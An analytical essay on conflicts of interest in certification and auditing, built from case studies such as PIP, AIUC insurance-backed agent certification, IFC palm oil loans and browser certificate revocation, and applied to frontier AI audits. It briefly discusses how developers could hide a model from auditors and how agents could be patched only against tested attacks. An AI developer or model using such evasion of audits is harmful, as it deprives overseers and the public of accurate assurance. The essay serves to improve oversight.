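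TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and the related documents before the visits. The auditors did not test the implants or examine the company's purchase records, which would have shown that PIP bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or inspect business records, though they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was responsible, and a Paris appeal court found it negligent in 2021.

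Nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland knew about the industrial gel, so the choice between *f* and *pL* doesn't describe what happened. Payment may still have had an indirect effect. Unannounced inspections and searches of invoices would have cost more and annoyed clients, who could have moved to a less thorough certifier.

The EU has since made the audits harder to prepare for. Notified bodies must now visit makers of riskier medical devices unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. In 2013 the European Commission also recommended that notified bodies compare the quantity of crucial materials a manufacturer bought or made with the number of finished products.

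### A market with few developers and few auditors

Frontier AI has a handful of large developers, few auditors and much higher audit fees than Gujarat. Suppose an auditor would earn a hypothetical $1 million next year by passing a client. If the chance of discovery were 1%, honesty would be more profitable only if the auditor risked losing more than $100 million. Many specialist firms have much less than that to lose. If an oversight body repeated one audit in five and caught half of the false passes among them, the chance of discovery would be 10%, and a possible loss of just over $10 million would be enough.

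Back-checks are therefore a promising part of the Gujarat reform to copy, but they depend on measurements that a second person can repeat. An engineering college could resample a chimney the auditor had tested. But two evaluators who disagree about whether a model would deceive its users may both be honest, so an oversight body would have trouble proving that either had lied. Back-checks should work better for factual claims, such as whether the developer ran a particular test before release and on which version of the model.

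Random assignment also works less well with few auditors. Gujarat had 34 to 42 active audit firms, depending on the year, whereas conflicts of interest might leave a frontier developer with two or three candidates. The developer could guess which auditor it would get, and each new auditor would need months to learn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to invest in understanding its client. A fixed term of several years, during which the developer cannot dismiss the auditor, would probably keep much of the benefit.

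The emissions tests are more like ISO/IEC 42001 certification than like audits of frontier models. As more certifiers gain accreditation, an ordinary software company can choose among many firms that sell the same certificate, as a driver chooses among garages. Accreditors should watch for certifiers that almost never fail a client, and for clients that switch certifiers after a bad audit.

Credit ratings are a closer match for frontier AI, because both markets have few auditors and a few powerful clients. In a sample of deals in subprime mortgage securities that Bolton and colleagues cite, 12 firms supplied 80% of the rating agencies' business. Strausz's argument for having few certifiers assumes a long series of clients, none of which matters much by itself. A certifier with six clients has a lot to lose by offending any of them, even if it has no competitors.

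Regulators may also hesitate to punish an auditor that nobody can replace. In 2005, after Andersen's collapse had left four large accounting firms, American prosecutors agreed not to take KPMG to trial over illegal tax shelters if it paid $456 million and changed its practices. A conviction could have left only three. If only two or three organisations can audit frontier models, they may not take the threat of losing their licences very seriously.

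Large accounting firms would bring more reputation to AI auditing, but Enron shows why size isn't enough to keep audits honest. A firm could reduce the risk of a dishonest verdict by having someone outside the audit team approve it, and by basing the lead auditor's pay on the quality of the work instead of on keeping the client. The factory audits suggest that changing the team from time to time would also help, although replacing evaluators who have spent months in a developer's offices would mean losing some of their knowledge of its systems.

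Like PIP, an AI developer could hide evidence from its auditor, such as a whole model, no matter who chooses and pays the auditor. The equivalent of checking PIP's silicone purchases would be to compare the computing power the developer bought with the training runs it disclosed. A large unexplained gap could mean that it had trained a model the auditor never saw.

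## What changes when the certifier also funds or insures the firm it certifies

A certifier that must pay for the damage its client causes has a reason to search for hidden faults, even ones nobody would blame it for missing. Companies that sell insurance together with AI safety certificates rely on this argument. Other financial ties can have the opposite effect. A lender that denies its own borrower a certificate may lose part of its loan, and a standard owner that collects a royalty on every labelled product earns less when fewer firms qualify.

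### How each tie changes the incentive

An ordinary certifier that cares only about money passes an undeserving client when *f*, the income from keeping it, exceeds *p × L*, the expected cost of discovery. If the certifier also insures the client, it collects a premium *m* and has to pay claims. Suppose the client has a chance *q* of causing an accident that does damage *D*, and the policy pays at most *M*. The certifier then passes the client when

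f + m > p × L + q × min(D, M)

where min(*D*, *M*) is the smaller of the damage and the policy limit.

In this example with invented numbers, a certifier has $30,000 of future income at stake, a 1% chance of discovery and $2 million to lose. Its policies have a $5 million limit, and the premium is $100,000 unless the table gives another figure.

| Certifier's position | Client's risk | Gain from passing | Expected cost to certifier | Decision | Expected damage |
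|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells no insurance | 4% chance of $10 million | $30,000 | $20,000 | Pass | $400,000 |
| Insures the client | 4% chance of $10 million | $130,000 | $220,000 | Refuse | $400,000 |
| Insures the client | 1% chance of $1 billion | $130,000 | $70,000 | Pass | $10 million |
| Insures the client for $250,000 | 4% chance of $10 million | $280,000 | $220,000 | Pass | $400,000 |
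| Arranges cover for a 20% commission and pays no claims | 4% chance of $10 million | $50,000 | $20,000 | Pass | $400,000 |

Insurance makes the certifier refuse a client with a moderate risk of a moderate accident, but it works badly for rare catastrophes. A client that might do $1 billion of damage can have 25 times the expected damage of the moderate-risk client but only a quarter of the expected claims, because nearly all of the damage would be above the policy limit.

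An insurer that notices a danger can also charge a higher premium for it. At a premium of $250,000, the certifier expects to profit from the bad client, so it can still issue the certificate. A buyer who could see the premium would learn more from it than from the mark, but premiums are usually private.

A certifier that earns commission on insurance but pays no claims has a stronger reason to pass a bad client than one that sells no insurance. In this example, refusing the client becomes the better choice only if the certifier bears more than 15% of the claims.

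A lender or investor that certifies a client has different incentives before and after it commits its money. Beforehand, a lender wants to avoid clients that might not repay, so it is careful about faults that threaten the client's profits and much less careful about harm to other people. Afterwards, failing the client can reduce the value of the lender's own investment. If a lender has $50 million outstanding and failing the client would cut the expected repayment by 2%, it stands to lose $1 million by being honest. With the same 1% chance of discovery and $30,000 of other income, it would fail the client only if a scandal would cost it more than $103 million.

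Standard owners often leave decisions about individual applicants to separate certifiers, so royalties affect them mainly when they write the rules. Suppose a stricter rule would exclude a tenth of the firms that use a mark and cut its owner's annual income from £30 million to £27 million. The owner gains from the rule only if it protects more than £3 million of income by keeping buyers' trust. The owner is certain to lose the royalties immediately, even though buyers might have kept trusting the mark without the rule.

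### Insurers that test other people's products

Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, co-founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), make the case for insurers in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host invested in their company. They think an insurer will avoid needlessly heavy requirements because it wants to sell more policies, and lax ones because it pays the claims. Kvist's earliest example is the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin helped set up in Philadelphia in 1752, which inspected houses before covering them. The founders also cite Underwriters Laboratories and the crash tests that car insurers pay for.

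Underwriters Laboratories began in Chicago in 1894, when William Merrill, an electrical engineer, persuaded fire insurers to pay for a laboratory to test electrical equipment. The insurers were losing money on electrical fires and did not make the equipment, so they had good reason to want bad products to fail its tests. Within about 25 years, manufacturers' fees had replaced the insurers' money. UL Solutions, as the company is now called, sells testing and certification to manufacturers and has traded on the New York Stock Exchange since 2024. Only the early years support the case for insurer funding, because the later record is evidence about a certifier funded by applicants' fees.

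FM Approvals still belongs to an insurance group. Its parent, FM, began in 1835, when the Rhode Island mill owner Zachariah Allen could not get a lower premium for making his mill safer and founded a mutual insurer with other owners. Manufacturers pay FM Approvals to test products such as sprinklers and fire doors, and FM insures many of the buildings that contain them. Suppose 200 insured factories install the same faulty sprinkler model, and the fault adds 0.1 percentage points to each factory's yearly chance of a $20 million fire. FM's expected claims would rise by $4 million a year, far more than it could earn by testing one sprinkler model.

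American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which takes no fee from the firms whose products it rates and usually buys the cars it crashes. When it introduced a harder frontal test in 2012, only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars earned one of its top two ratings. It published all the results, and the manufacturers could not stop it by withdrawing their cars or hiring another tester.

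In all these cases, the insurers covered the people who used the products, or their property. They did not rely on premiums from the manufacturer seeking approval, so wrongly approving a product brought them claims but no new policyholder. Under AIUC's model, by contrast, the AI vendor seeking the certificate also buys the insurance.

Boiler insurance is a closer precedent. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has insured and inspected its customers' boilers since 1866, and many American states accept inspections by qualified insurance inspectors. A boiler explosion is sudden and obvious, and much of the damage is to property the insurer covers. By contrast, an AI agent that leaks data slowly, or gives thousands of people slightly wrong advice, could do a lot of harm before anyone made a claim.

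### Who does what at AIUC

AIUC raised $15 million when it launched in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that its investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. By September 2026 it had raised $40 million, according to Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026). Its income comes from both certification fees and insurance premiums, according to Preqin's investor database entry *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*.

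| Party | What it does | How it earns money |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Writes the standard, accredits auditors, tests the agent, issues the certificate and arranges insurance | Certification fees and a share of premiums |
| Audit firm | Collects evidence about the other controls and writes the report | Fees for audit work |
| Insurance carrier | Issues the policy and pays claims | Premiums, less AIUC's commission |
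| AI vendor | Chooses the agent and the auditor, and may buy cover | Sales to customers who want the certificate |

AIUC makes the final decision on the certificate, so the auditor has less power than its title suggests. According to Sensiba, the testing phase includes finding and fixing vulnerabilities, so AIUC may see an agent fail and later certify a repaired version. This is useful to customers if the repair is general, but if the vendor has only blocked the attacks AIUC tried, the agent will pass the next test without being much safer. Schellman, the other accredited auditor, says it provides "certification guidance" as well as collecting evidence independently. Guidance may only mean explaining the procedure, but advice on how to design the controls would undermine that independence.

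*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports that AIUC's founders answer the charge of a conflict of interest by arguing that, because of the insurance, losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. The strength of this argument depends on who pays the claims. *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide from the AI security testing company Mindgard, cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurance carrier. On this account, AIUC designs the cover, sets the price and keeps a commission, while a licensed partner issues the policy and pays claims. The guide names Beazley, a specialist insurer, as one partner.

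If that is right, AIUC resembles the commission-earning certifier in the last row of the first table more than the insurers that Kvist and Dattani cite. It could still lose money when AI agents fail, because agencies that arrange insurance often earn a bonus that shrinks as claims rise, and a carrier that lost heavily on AIUC's clients could stop working with it. But these losses come later and are smaller than the claims themselves. To show how much the insurance motivates it to certify carefully, AIUC would need to publish the share of claims it bears.

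The carrier has good reason to be careful because it pays the claims. It could ask for failed test results as well as the certificate, repeat some tests with its own engineers, or exclude a risk it distrusts. That would give buyers a second check by a firm that earns nothing from the certificate. But the carrier may rely on AIUC's tests, because few insurers employ people who can examine an AI agent.

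### From test results to a premium

ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, was the first to obtain an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers what the company's voice agents do when customers deploy them, and it followed more than 5,000 simulations of attacks and other difficult situations, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round* (Gallin, 2025) reports that, according to AIUC, audit results affect both the price of cover and whether a vendor can get it. A vendor therefore has a reason to improve beyond what the certificate requires.

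Insurers normally set prices from past losses. Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that this doesn't work for AI agents, because the available history mostly covers older systems and firms often absorb small losses without reporting them. He proposes using the results of simulated attacks instead. These can show that one agent resists manipulation better than another, but to set a premium, an insurer must also estimate how often real customers or attackers will create similar situations and how much each failure will cost.

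Suppose an agent fails 1% of simulated attacks, each successful attack costs $50,000, and AIUC expects ten real attacks a year. Expected losses are $5,000 a year. If there are 1,000 attacks a year instead, expected losses are $500,000, although the test result is the same. An insurer that underestimates the number of attacks could therefore pass a dangerous agent in good faith. It will learn to estimate better from the claims it pays, but only after the attacks have caused losses.

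A single fault can also affect many clients at once. If 100 insured agents use the same underlying model and a new attack works on all of them, an insurer with a $5 million limit on each policy could face $500 million in claims. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, recommended tracking how many institutions rely on the same model or agent platform. The same information would help a carrier decide how many AIUC clients it can safely insure. A carrier that cannot pay all the claims will go bankrupt, which limits its losses much as a policy limit does.

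### What stays uninsured

Insurance works best for losses like those Dattani described, which ranged from thousands of dollars at small firms to about a million at large ones. Neely reports AIUC's premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. A policy with a $5 million limit would pay 2.5% of that. The vendor would owe the rest if a court held it responsible, and many start-ups could not pay.

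The podcast's host accepts that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest AI risks, leaving the government as insurer of last resort, but he thinks the government would still benefit from the standards and audits. That is plausible where the same control, such as a limit on which tools an agent may use, prevents both small and large accidents, but less so for a danger that produces no small claims first. Insurers also have no financial reason to prevent AI from wiping out humanity because, as Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, there would be nobody left to sue, so nobody would pay.

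Other firms sell similar packages. Reinsurance News described one from the insurer Chaucer and the AI risk company Armilla that combines insurance with certification of AI models and sets rules in advance for dividing a claim between AI failures and ordinary cyberattacks. Competition could help buyers if insurers compare their claims and stop accepting weak certificates, but it could also let a vendor that fails one provider's tests try another.

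### The World Bank's palm oil loans

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, checks whether the projects it finances meet its own environmental and social standards. IFC has money at stake in these projects, so its review is not an independent audit.

IFC staff put a project in category A if it could cause significant harm, B if it could cause limited harm that the client could readily address, and C if it could cause little or no harm. Category C projects received much less scrutiny. Between 2003 and 2008, IFC made four investments in the Wilmar Group, one of the world's largest palm oil companies. Two financed its trade in Indonesian palm oil and two financed a refinery in Ukraine.

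In July 2007 a group of charities, smallholders and indigenous people's organisations complained to IFC's Compliance Advisor/Ombudsman (CAO), which reports to the World Bank Group's president instead of to IFC's managers. They alleged that Wilmar's plantations had cleared primary forest, burned land illegally and taken indigenous people's land. CAO (2009) examined how IFC had handled these risks and found that staff who wanted to make the investments had repeatedly prevailed over the environmental specialists:

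| Investment | What environmental staff first proposed | Final category | CAO's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade finance, approved 2004 | B | C | The category was wrong |
| Ukrainian refinery, approved June 2006 | A, including the Indonesian supply chain | B, refinery only | IFC's reason for leaving out the supply chain was invalid |
| Trade finance, approved December 2006 | Not stated | C | The category was wrong |
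| Refinery expansion, approved 2008 | Not stated | B | IFC failed to assess the supply chain |

IFC recognised that a C rating would greatly improve its chances of closing the first deal, and that a successful first deal could lead to others. It also knew that people would see its funding as an endorsement of Indonesian palm oil. Its loan therefore worked rather like a certification mark, but the staff who decided how closely to review the deal were under pressure to lend.

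IFC argued that it could not trace the refinery's oil to particular plantations. But it had also stated that the origin of most of the oil was known, and Wilmar reported in its 2006 annual report that an outside party had verified that its oil was traceable. IFC was partly reassured by Wilmar's membership of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, a certification body, although the Roundtable had no working system for checking plantations at the time. Stricter IFC standards came into force in 2006, but CAO found no significant change in the scope of IFC's reviews of the later investments.

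The ombudsman's independence mattered, because IFC's own environmental department had raised the right concerns and lost the argument. But the process was slow. CAO decided in September 2008 that the complaint deserved a full audit, but IFC's board approved the fourth investment seven weeks later. The audit appeared the following June, almost two years after the complaint. IFC then suspended new palm oil investments, as The Jakarta Post (2009) reported, and CAO (2010) published a follow-up on IFC's response. The World Bank Group ended the suspension in 2011 after adopting a new strategy for the sector.

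Lenders can sometimes pressure a client by threatening to withhold money, but only while the client needs the loan. After another complaint in November 2011, CAO opened a second case about Wilmar's supply chain. The refinery's operator repaid its loan early, in July 2013.

### Subsidised insulation in Britain

Britain's Energy Company Obligation requires energy suppliers to pay for insulation and other improvements, mostly in low-income homes, and the suppliers recover the cost through customers' bills. The work must meet published standards, installers need certificates, and TrustMark, a government-endorsed quality scheme, registers every project. Despite these protections, officials estimated from inspections that 98% of homes with external wall insulation had major problems that needed repair, compared with 29% of homes with internal wall insulation, according to the National Audit Office's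 *Energy efficiency installations under the Energy Company Obligation* (2025). The estimates cover work done before mid-January 2025 under the current obligation and a smaller related scheme.

Suppliers had to deliver a set amount of energy savings, and they paid installers according to the savings each project promised. Suppliers had to confirm that the installer was registered with TrustMark, but they had no other specific duty to check the quality of the work. A bad installation still counted towards a supplier's target unless the regulator had grounds to reject it, so suppliers had little to gain by finding faults.

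A retrofit coordinator was supposed to protect the household by overseeing the project and checking that it met the standard. But the installer often hired and paid the coordinator, and sometimes both worked for the same business. Coordinators who rejected poor work risked losing their next job.

Certifiers inspected between 3% and 7% of each installer's external wall jobs, depending on the installer's record. Suppose, with invented figures, that doing a job properly costs an installer £2,000 more than doing it badly, and that repairing a bad one costs £10,000. If certifiers inspect 3% of jobs, an installer that does all its work badly saves £2,000 per home and expects to pay £300 per home in repairs. Good work would be cheaper only if they inspected more than 20% of jobs. Installers could also keep their inspection rate low by moving to a new certifier with no record of their earlier faults,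 or by holding certificates from several at once. Some installers may have under-reported how many jobs they had done. Britain's national accreditor confirmed that the certifiers had carried out the required number of inspections, but later discovered that the certifiers' records listed too few installations.

TrustMark carried out its own inspections and got most of its income from a £45 fee for each installation. It charged the fee whatever the quality of the work, so it had no direct reason to approve a bad job. But the fees came in only as the scheme grew, and TrustMark had to build its systems beforehand. It told the National Audit Office that it could not afford enough trained inspectors. A government-commissioned review found no evidence that officials had calculated whether TrustMark's income would cover the checking they expected. TrustMark's analysts did not have all the tools they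 needed until the second half of 2024, after yearly installations under the main scheme had more than tripled in two years.

Repairs to external insulation normally cost £5,000 to £18,000 per home if done before serious damage sets in. For the 22,000 to 23,000 affected homes, that comes to between £110 million and £414 million. The installer is liable, and if it has closed down, a guarantee should cover up to £20,000 per home. In the worst case TrustMark had seen, repairs cost more than £250,000. The guarantee providers had the kind of financial interest that AIUC's founders want to use, but they did not decide who received a certificate.

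Two other insulation schemes also used TrustMark, but the government funded them through grants to councils and housing associations. Inspectors found major problems with 12% of their external wall insulation and 10% of their internal wall insulation. The scheme whose funders mainly needed to reach a target had the worst results of the three. The homes and installers may also have differed, so the funding alone may not explain the gap.

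### The Marine Stewardship Council's logo

The Marine Stewardship Council owns the blue label on fish from fisheries that meet its sustainability standard. WWF, the conservation charity, and Unilever, then a large buyer of frozen fish, founded it in 1997. Fisheries pay independent certifiers to assess them. The Council earns most of its income from companies that put the label on products, typically through an annual fee and a royalty of 0.5% of wholesale sales. If a fishery's labelled fish sells for £100 million wholesale a year, the Council would receive £500,000 in annual royalties, probably far more than the certifier earns from the whole assessment.

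Critics say that this gives the Council an interest in certifying large fisheries, and so in writing criteria that those fisheries can meet. In 2013, Claire Christian and colleagues reviewed 19 formal objections that conservation groups and others had lodged against certifications. Only one had prevented a fishery from being certified. Christian and colleagues argued that the standard was too lenient and gave certifiers too much discretion.

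The Council replies that certifiers, not the Council, decide which fisheries pass and that they receive none of the royalties. It adds that its own income depends on shoppers trusting the label. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the Council sells individual certificates, but a weaker one to the complaint about lenient criteria, because the Council writes those itself. A low success rate for objections does not settle the matter either, since it could mean that certifiers were usually right or that the rules left objectors little to argue with.

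Royalties have one advantage over audit fees. An owner that depends on the mark for most of its income should care what happens to the mark in ten years, while a certifier that loses one client may not. This applies Strausz's argument about future profits to the owner of a standard. The argument holds only if buyers eventually notice when the criteria are too weak, and shoppers cannot check how many fish are left in the sea.

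### Developers' money in evaluators' budgets

In AI, the support often goes the other way, from the developer to the people who assess it. Anthropic pays Accenture an ordinary fee, for example, while METR receives free computing. An evaluator that would otherwise have to spend $2 million on computing depends on the developer about as much as one that receives a $2 million grant.

How much a developer's support affects an evaluator's honesty depends on how likely a harsh report is to end that support. If the chance is 20%, an evaluator receiving $2 million of computing has an expected loss of $400,000 from publishing such a report. The expected loss is zero if the developer commits the support in advance and cannot withdraw it. A general research grant agreed several years ahead can therefore leave an evaluator freer to criticize the developer than a small contract that comes up for renewal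 every few months.

A dispute over FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, showed why disclosure matters. The research organisation Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024 but did not reveal until late December that OpenAI had funded it. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. Yet Epoch AI still published a result that was awkward for its funder. In April 2025 it reported that the released version of OpenAI's o3 model solved about 10% of the problems, whereas OpenAI had announced a score of over 25% in December. Differences in computing power and in the problems used may explain the gap. The example may not carry over to safety certification, because mathematical ability is a less sensitive subject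 than whether a model is dangerous.

Developers can fund evaluators through an intermediary. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropists, created the AI Safety Fund, which began with more than $10 million for independent research, including evaluations. A grant from such a fund would not end just because one company disliked the results. But if the companies control the fund together, an evaluator still has reason to avoid a conclusion that all of them would dislike, such as that none of their models is safe to release.

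Philanthropic funders can have the same tie. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is a major donor to AI safety research. Such a donor may care far more about safety than about returns, and nothing suggests Tallinn has influenced a verdict. An evaluator should still disclose when one of its large donors owns part of a company it assesses, as an auditor would disclose shares held by its partners.

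### Which safeguards address which tie

| Safeguard | Example | What it left unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Separate decision-makers | IFC's environmental department | Investment staff could overrule it |
| Outside appeals | IFC's ombudsman | The fourth loan went ahead during the case |
| Published accounts | The Marine Stewardship Council's reports on its royalties | The Council still earns more when sales grow |
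| Fees due whether the applicant passes or fails | TrustMark's £45 charge | The income did not pay for enough inspections |

Separating the people who judge from the people who sell helps only when the judges have the final word. At IFC, investment staff could overrule the separate department, and on British insulation projects, installers could replace the separate coordinator. The Marine Stewardship Council's separation is stronger because the certifiers belong to other organisations. AIUC could take a similar step by letting an audit firm or the insurance carrier refuse a certificate that AIUC wanted to grant.

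Appeals depend on someone knowing about the harm and having the means to complain. People living near Wilmar's plantations could see forest disappearing, and charities helped them make their case. Households with badly fitted insulation often noticed the problem only when mould appeared. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI agent may not know that an agent was involved, let alone that it was certified. An appeals system for AI marks would therefore have to accept complaints from employees, researchers and competitors as well as victims. It would also need the power to suspend a certificate while it investigates.

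Published accounts are the cheapest safeguard, and they help most when they break income down by source. A buyer would learn more from knowing how much AIUC earns from certification and how much from insurance, what share of claims it bears, and how many applicants fail than from its total revenue. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC asked for at least one published example of a deployment that an institution had restricted, delayed or rejected because the evidence was inadequate. AIUC could meet the same standard by publishing its own refusals without naming the vendors.

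Charging applicants whether they pass or fail removes the most obvious incentive to pass them, but the certifier usually earns more after certification. A fishery that fails the assessment pays no royalties, an AI agent that fails may bring in no insurance premium, and a borrower that fails pays no interest. The certifier could pay this income into a separate fund for spot checks by someone else. It would then gain less from a false pass and be more likely to be caught.

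## Do public registries and revocation keep a mark honest?

A spot check protects buyers only if somebody then cancels the bad certificate and buyers find out. A company can leave a certificate on its website long after the certificate has lapsed, just as some former members of Safe Harbor kept claiming to be members. A public registry lets buyers check such claims, but only if its entries are detailed enough and up to date.

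### What an entry has to show

| Part of the entry | What a buyer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Exact product and version | Whether the assessment covered the model now on sale or an older one |
| Scope | Whether it covered the whole system, one component or only the company's procedures |
| Assessor | Who did the work and who accredited them |
| Route | Whether the developer declared compliance or an outsider audited it |
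| Dates | When the assessment took place and when the certificate expires |
| History | Whether anyone has suspended, narrowed or withdrawn the certificate before |

If a registry doesn't show each certificate's history, a developer that regained its certificate last week looks the same as one that never lost it. Listing the assessor's name is most useful when buyers can search by it, because they can then see whether one small firm has certified hundreds of developers.

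### Rejections that nobody sees

A complete history would include failed applications, but certifiers rarely publish those. In the opening example, a developer that passed a strict auditor had an 88% chance of being compliant. A developer that failed, changed nothing and then passed with a second strict auditor would have only a 31% chance, if the two auditors' mistakes are independent. A registry that lists only passes shows both developers identically.

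Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, explain why rejections stay hidden and how this affects where sellers apply. Their model has strict certifiers, which pass only excellent products, and lenient ones, which also pass adequate products. The seller does not know in advance how good its product is. In a simplified version, a seller that tries a strict certifier first, and a lenient one if that fails, can expect to earn

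ρS(1) + (1 − ρ)δS(r)

and a seller that goes straight to a lenient certifier earns *S(r)*. Here ρ is the chance that the product is excellent. *S(r)* is what the product earns if buyers think it has a chance *r* of being excellent, and *r* is what they believe about products with the lenient mark. The factor δ is the share of the product's value that remains after the delay of a second application.

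Suppose a product earns $10 million if buyers know it is excellent, $4 million if they know it is only adequate, and $7 million if they think the chances are even. Half of all products are excellent, and a second application costs a tenth of the product's value. While buyers think a product with the lenient mark has an even chance of being excellent, sellers earn $8.15 million on average by trying the strict certifier first, compared with $7 million by going straight to the lenient one. Every seller therefore tries the strict certifier first. Buyers then realise that any product with the lenient mark must have failed with the strict certifier, and its value drops to $4 million. Sellers now average $6.8 million, less than the $7 million they would have earned if all had gone straight to the lenient certifier, but a seller that did so alone would earn only $4 million.

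If certifiers had to publish rejections, sellers would earn $6.8 million from the start by trying the strict one first and $7 million by choosing the lenient one, so they would choose the lenient one. Publication therefore helps sellers as a group. It may hurt buyers, because every product would have the lenient mark and buyers could no longer tell which are excellent.

That result assumes that certifiers never make mistakes and that buyers draw the right conclusions. Farhi and colleagues acknowledge that the case for publication would be stronger if buyers were naive. It is also stronger for AI audits, where mistakes are likely and a second audit may be more favorable only by chance.

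Certifiers have little reason to publish rejections voluntarily. In the example, a strict certifier with no competitors could charge up to $1.15 million if it kept rejections secret, but would attract no clients at any price if it published them. A disclosure rule would have to come from a law or a standard owner, apply to every certifier, and cover informal trials. Farhi and colleagues quote a legal scholar's complaint that credit rating agencies sold clients advice on their likely rating, so a client could drop its request before there was anything to disclose. An AI auditor's "readiness assessment" could let developers do the same. A fair registry would also record repairs, since a developer that fails, fixes the fault and then passes has earned its certificate.

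### How browsers decide which websites to trust

Revocation is effective on the web. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate showing that the site's operator controls the address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser accepts only those from issuers on its maker's list. To stay on the list, issuers must pass a yearly audit, which they pay for themselves. But Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft each decide which issuers to trust, and none of them depends on issuers' fees.

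An issuer can revoke a single website's certificate, and a browser maker can stop trusting the issuer. If the browser maker does this, people who visit websites that use the issuer's certificates see a full-page warning. They don't have to look anything up, because the browser checks the certificate on every visit.

### DigiNotar, 2011

On 19 July 2011, DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, detected that an intruder had used its systems to create false certificates. It revoked the ones it found but missed one for Google's websites, and it told neither the browser makers nor the public. In late August, a Gmail user in Iran reported that Chrome was warning him about Google's certificate. Chrome contained a list of the issuers Google used, and DigiNotar was not on it.

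Google, Mozilla and Microsoft announced within about two days that they would stop trusting DigiNotar. Fox-IT, a security company that investigated the attack, found that around 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate. The certificate could have let someone read those users' email. DigiNotar had passed its audits, yet Fox-IT found a weak password that gave access to all the machines that issued certificates, as well as servers without antivirus software.

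The Dutch government used DigiNotar certificates for official websites, and Mozilla at first made an exception for them at the government's request. Mozilla ended the exception after the government withdrew its own trust on 3 September because of Fox-IT's findings. Microsoft still delayed its update in the Netherlands by about a week to give officials time to replace certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September.

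### Symantec, 2017

DigiNotar could keep its breach secret for almost six weeks because outsiders could not see which certificates it had issued. Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. An issuer submits each certificate to a log, which returns a signed timestamp, and browsers can reject certificates that lack one. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

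Google did so in September 2015 and found that Symantec, one of the largest issuers, had created a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec dismissed the employees responsible. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more improper certificates in the logs. Symantec counted 127. Google put the number at 30,000 or more, because it included every certificate that Symantec's outside partners had approved without adequate supervision. Symantec called Google's claims exaggerated.

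Symantec's certificates made up more than 30% of all valid ones in early 2015. If Google had rejected them overnight, much of the web would have shown warnings, and users might have learned to click past them. The browser makers negotiated for months before settling on a plan in July 2017. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October 2018, 21 months after Ayer's report. Mozilla delayed its last step by about two months because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still had not switched.

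Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake of about 30% in the buyer. DigiNotar's owners had lost their entire investment. An issuer too important to remove quickly has time to find a buyer, so its size protects it from part of the penalty.

### Entrust, 2024

The faults at Entrust, one of the oldest issuers, were much smaller. In March 2024 Ryan Dickson, who works on Chrome's list of trusted issuers, alerted the company to one of them. According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024), about 26,668 certificates lacked a required link to a policy document. In its incident report (van Brouwershaven, 2024, in *Entrust*), the company accepted that it should have revoked all of them within five days of learning of the fault.

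Entrust instead supported a proposal to change the rule. A commenter on *Entrust*, Mozilla's public record of the fault, objected that a new rule would not excuse existing certificates and that Entrust should stop knowingly issuing faulty ones. Mozilla recorded that by 1 May, eight weeks after Entrust's first report, Entrust had revoked only 55% of the affected certificates. Entrust attributed the delay to customer-related reasons and confusion about the rules. In another case that spring, the company decided not to revoke 6,008 certificates that conflicted with an error in its own policy document.

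Entrust had delayed revocation before. Wilson (2024), writing to Entrust for Mozilla, listed a case in which the company issued 395 certificates with "NA" in place of a state or province and missed the deadline for revoking them. Mozilla asked for a report and commitments by 7 June. Entrust's first reply lacked detail, according to Ristić (2024) in *Entrust in Trouble*, and a longer one did not satisfy its critics.

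Google announced its decision on 27 June. Its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Chrome would reject Entrust certificates dated after 11 November, but existing ones would keep working until they expired, which could take about 13 months. DigiCert, by then a competitor of Entrust, reports that Apple and Mozilla followed with cut-off dates of 15 and 30 November. Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) called the decision disappointing and attributed the recent faults to a misreading of the rules. It said the further errors Entrust made while trying to fix them did not affect security.

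An issuer that will not inconvenience its customers over a small fault, such as a missing link, may also hesitate over a serious one, when every day of delay matters. That may justify the penalty, even if it looks excessive for a fault that endangers nobody.

| | DigiNotar | Symantec | Entrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the alarm | A Gmail user in Iran | An independent researcher | A member of Google's Chrome team |
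| From alarm to decision | About two days | Six months | About 16 weeks |
| Existing customers | Lost trust within days, apart from the Dutch exceptions | Had until April or October 2018 to switch | Could use certificates until they expired |

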